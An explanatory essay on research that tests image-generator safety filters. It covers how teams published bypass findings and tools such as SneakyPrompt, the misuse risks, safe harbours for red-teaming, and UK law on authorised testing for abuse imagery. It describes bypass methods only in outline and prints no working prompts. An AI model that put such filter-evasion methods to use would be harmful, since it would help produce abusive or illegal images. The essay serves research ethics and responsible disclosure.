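Users lose more when a service hides the rewritten prompt. Villa and colleagues presume that OpenAI returned it to help users find out why a picture had gone wrong and write better prompts. Without it, a user can't see that the service has changed the request. DALL-E 2's users had this problem in 2022, until the added words began to appear on signs in their pictures. A company that stops returning rewritten prompts could partly make up for this by publishing its rewriting rules.

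If ten generators shared a filter, a prompt that got past it on one might get past it on all ten. None of the prompts that Rando and colleagues wrote for Stable Diffusion worked on DALL-E 2, which had different safeguards. But improving the shared filter could protect users of all ten generators, including those run by small companies that could not have developed the improvement themselves.

### What three teams published

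Rando and colleagues published the most: the recovered concepts, their example prompts, links to the disturbing pictures and their notebook for testing the filter.

Yang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper, in May 2023, that SneakyPrompt's code was open source. To explain the method without explicit content, they added their own filter that banned cats and dogs, and showed how SneakyPrompt got pictures of those animals past it. They put the explicit results in an appendix.

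A program that searches for prompts that get past a filter can help an attacker for longer than a list of such prompts, because an operator can block every prompt on the list but the program may find others. The program is also more useful to developers, who can use it to test filters newer than the program itself.

In 2025, Villa and colleagues posted an encrypted copy of their full dataset alongside the redacted version, and other researchers can ask to use the full set. This gives the team some control over who reads the prompts, but someone has to answer requests and decide who counts as a researcher.

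Readers see a hash in place of each redacted prompt, made with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. The same prompt always produces the same hash, so an analyst can tell, without reading the prompt, that DALL-E refused it once and later accepted it.

A dictionary attack could still identify a few of the prompts. Villa and colleagues took their 42 base prompts from earlier studies, some of which printed examples. A reader could hash a printed example exactly as the team did and look for a match. A match would show how DALL-E had responded to that prompt, but the reader would not gain any new prompt.

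The practice of sharing prompts cautiously is older than the 2025 paper, so these three cases are weak evidence that researchers have become steadily more cautious. Villa and colleagues credit both SneakyPrompt and *Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 study, with setting the precedent for how they shared their prompts. Their paper still prints the extracted rewriting instructions in full and explains its bypass methods with examples.

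### What happened after publication

There is little evidence that these papers led to misuse. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation found in March 2023 that people on dark web forums were widely sharing a guide to making child abuse images with a mainstream image generator. In May, it found a guide to training models on existing abuse images. Both discoveries came after Rando and colleagues published their analysis, but the factsheet doesn't connect either guide to any research.

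The second guide was about training, and a list of the checker's concepts does not help with that. The foundation also found a web page with links to altered models that could depict 128 named victims of abuse. Anyone who runs such a model can leave the checker out, so publishing the checker's weaknesses would make little difference to them.

This doesn't prove that publication was harmless. Misuse would be hard to trace to a paper even if it were common, because people who use a published bypass have no reason to say where they learned it, and others can discover the same weakness independently.

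Publication most clearly helped other researchers. Yang and colleagues tested the examples from the 2022 paper, and Villa and colleagues built their test set from the prompts of three earlier teams, partly by writing to them for their data. Researchers also proposed new defences, but in 2025 Villa and colleagues wrote that these were still at an early stage, and that developers had not widely adopted them or tested them on systems like DALL-E.

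There is less evidence that the research improved the filters people used. CompVis did not change the checker's concepts after the 2022 paper, and OpenAI did not tell Yang and colleagues whether it had acted on their report.

Changes came faster after news coverage. Microsoft tightened the filters in Designer and Copilot Designer around the time journalists reported on the harmful pictures people could make with these tools. Researchers may therefore be able to pressure a company by describing what its filter lets through, without printing the prompts.

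### Testing against a service's rules

To measure how often a filter fails, researchers have to request banned pictures, which can break the service's rules. An automated system can't easily distinguish researchers from people who want the pictures. Villa and colleagues said that they used DALL-E as regular users within its rate limits, and that only team members handled the harmful material. But they also suggested that operators monitor for automated attacks. Such monitoring would also flag a researcher running SneakyPrompt, and the operator might suspend the researcher's account mid-study.

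Released weights can come with similar restrictions. For example, a researcher who circumvents the protections of a Black Forest Labs model to test them could lose the non-commercial licence.

Writing about AI services in general, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms and their enforcement discouraged good-faith testing, because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies had access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these inadequate, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

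"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action by the company if they acted in good faith and followed accepted rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

The second commitment is harder to carry out. A person trying to make fake nude pictures could claim to be a researcher, so the company needs a way to check. If it approves every tester itself, it can exclude its critics. Independent organisations such as universities could vouch for researchers instead, but someone without an institution, like the artist who reported Copilot Designer's gory pictures, might struggle to get approval.

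*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals for handling flaws that researchers find. The first is a standard report format that would make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and sort by urgency. The second is that developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws, whereas OpenAI's general bounties exclude most jailbreaks, and give researchers legal protection. The third is a shared system for passing a report to everyone the flaw might affect.

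Such a system could have sent Shane Jones's report about DALL-E 3 to both Microsoft and OpenAI, and each could have checked its own safeguards.

A standard report could also make bypass rates easier to compare if it recorded the version of the generator, the number of attempts per prompt and who judged the pictures. The report would be less useful for a filter that changes every week, unless the operator kept the old version for testing.

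### Pictures that are illegal to make

A company can promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts, but it can't give them permission to commit a crime. This limit matters most when they test whether a generator can produce sexual images of children.

British law has covered computer-made child sexual abuse images since 1994, when Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The term covers any image that appears to be a photograph, however someone made it. A less realistic picture may fall under a separate law from 2009, so a tester who asks for a drawing may still break the law. If the filter fails to block a test prompt, the tester may have committed an offence by generating the image.

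According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developers and child protection organisations therefore could not test models directly for this content. Most companies used indirect and imperfect methods instead. Two such methods were Stability AI's tests with prompts for adult nudity and researchers' tests with pictures of a child wearing glasses.

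In November 2025, the UK government announced that it would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models directly (press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that testers would examine models before release and that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Later that month, Lord Hanson of Flint presented the necessary amendments in the House of Lords (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

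Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on June 29, 2026. It allows the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges. A charity can rely on the defence only after the minister has made the regulations and authorised that charity.

The purpose of the testing can be to investigate whether someone has made or adapted a piece of technology to create illegal material, or whether people could use it to do so. The second would cover testing an ordinary image generator that its developer never intended for abuse.

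The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine, and require testers to pay fees that cover the government's costs. AISI planned to help design the safeguards in consultation with industry, child safety groups, police and academics. It expected the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", such as developers and charities. A university team that wanted to test a filter independently of developers might therefore not be authorised.

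The defence can cover more than child abuse images, because the Act's list of offences also includes extreme pornography and the creation of fake intimate images of adults without their consent. An authorised tester could therefore check for weaknesses like the one Mindgard found when its staff used ChatGPT to put public figures' faces on nude pictures. The list is mostly about sexual and obscene material, so researchers who test whether a filter stops an ordinary gory picture will not usually need this defence.

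American federal law also bans computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. The British defence does not apply in the United States, so a developer that wants to run the same test in both countries needs to make sure it is lawful in each.

The Act also affects what researchers can safely publish. It creates an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, of making, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images. A "thing" includes programs and "information in electronic form". As of August 2026, this offence had not come into force.

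The government's factsheet says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, and that it will not criminalise AI developers. A general program for testing filters, such as SneakyPrompt, would not normally fit the definition, because its makers did not design it for child abuse images. But a collection of prompts written specifically to produce such images might fit it. Preventing crime is a defence under the Act, and a researcher could argue that this was the collection's purpose, but would have to prove it.

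The Act also extends a ban on possessing guides to child sexual abuse so that it covers guidance on making AI-generated abuse images. A paper with working instructions for making such images could therefore put both its readers and its authors at legal risk. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by publishing only which safeguard failed and how often, and sharing the other details privately with the developer where the law allows.
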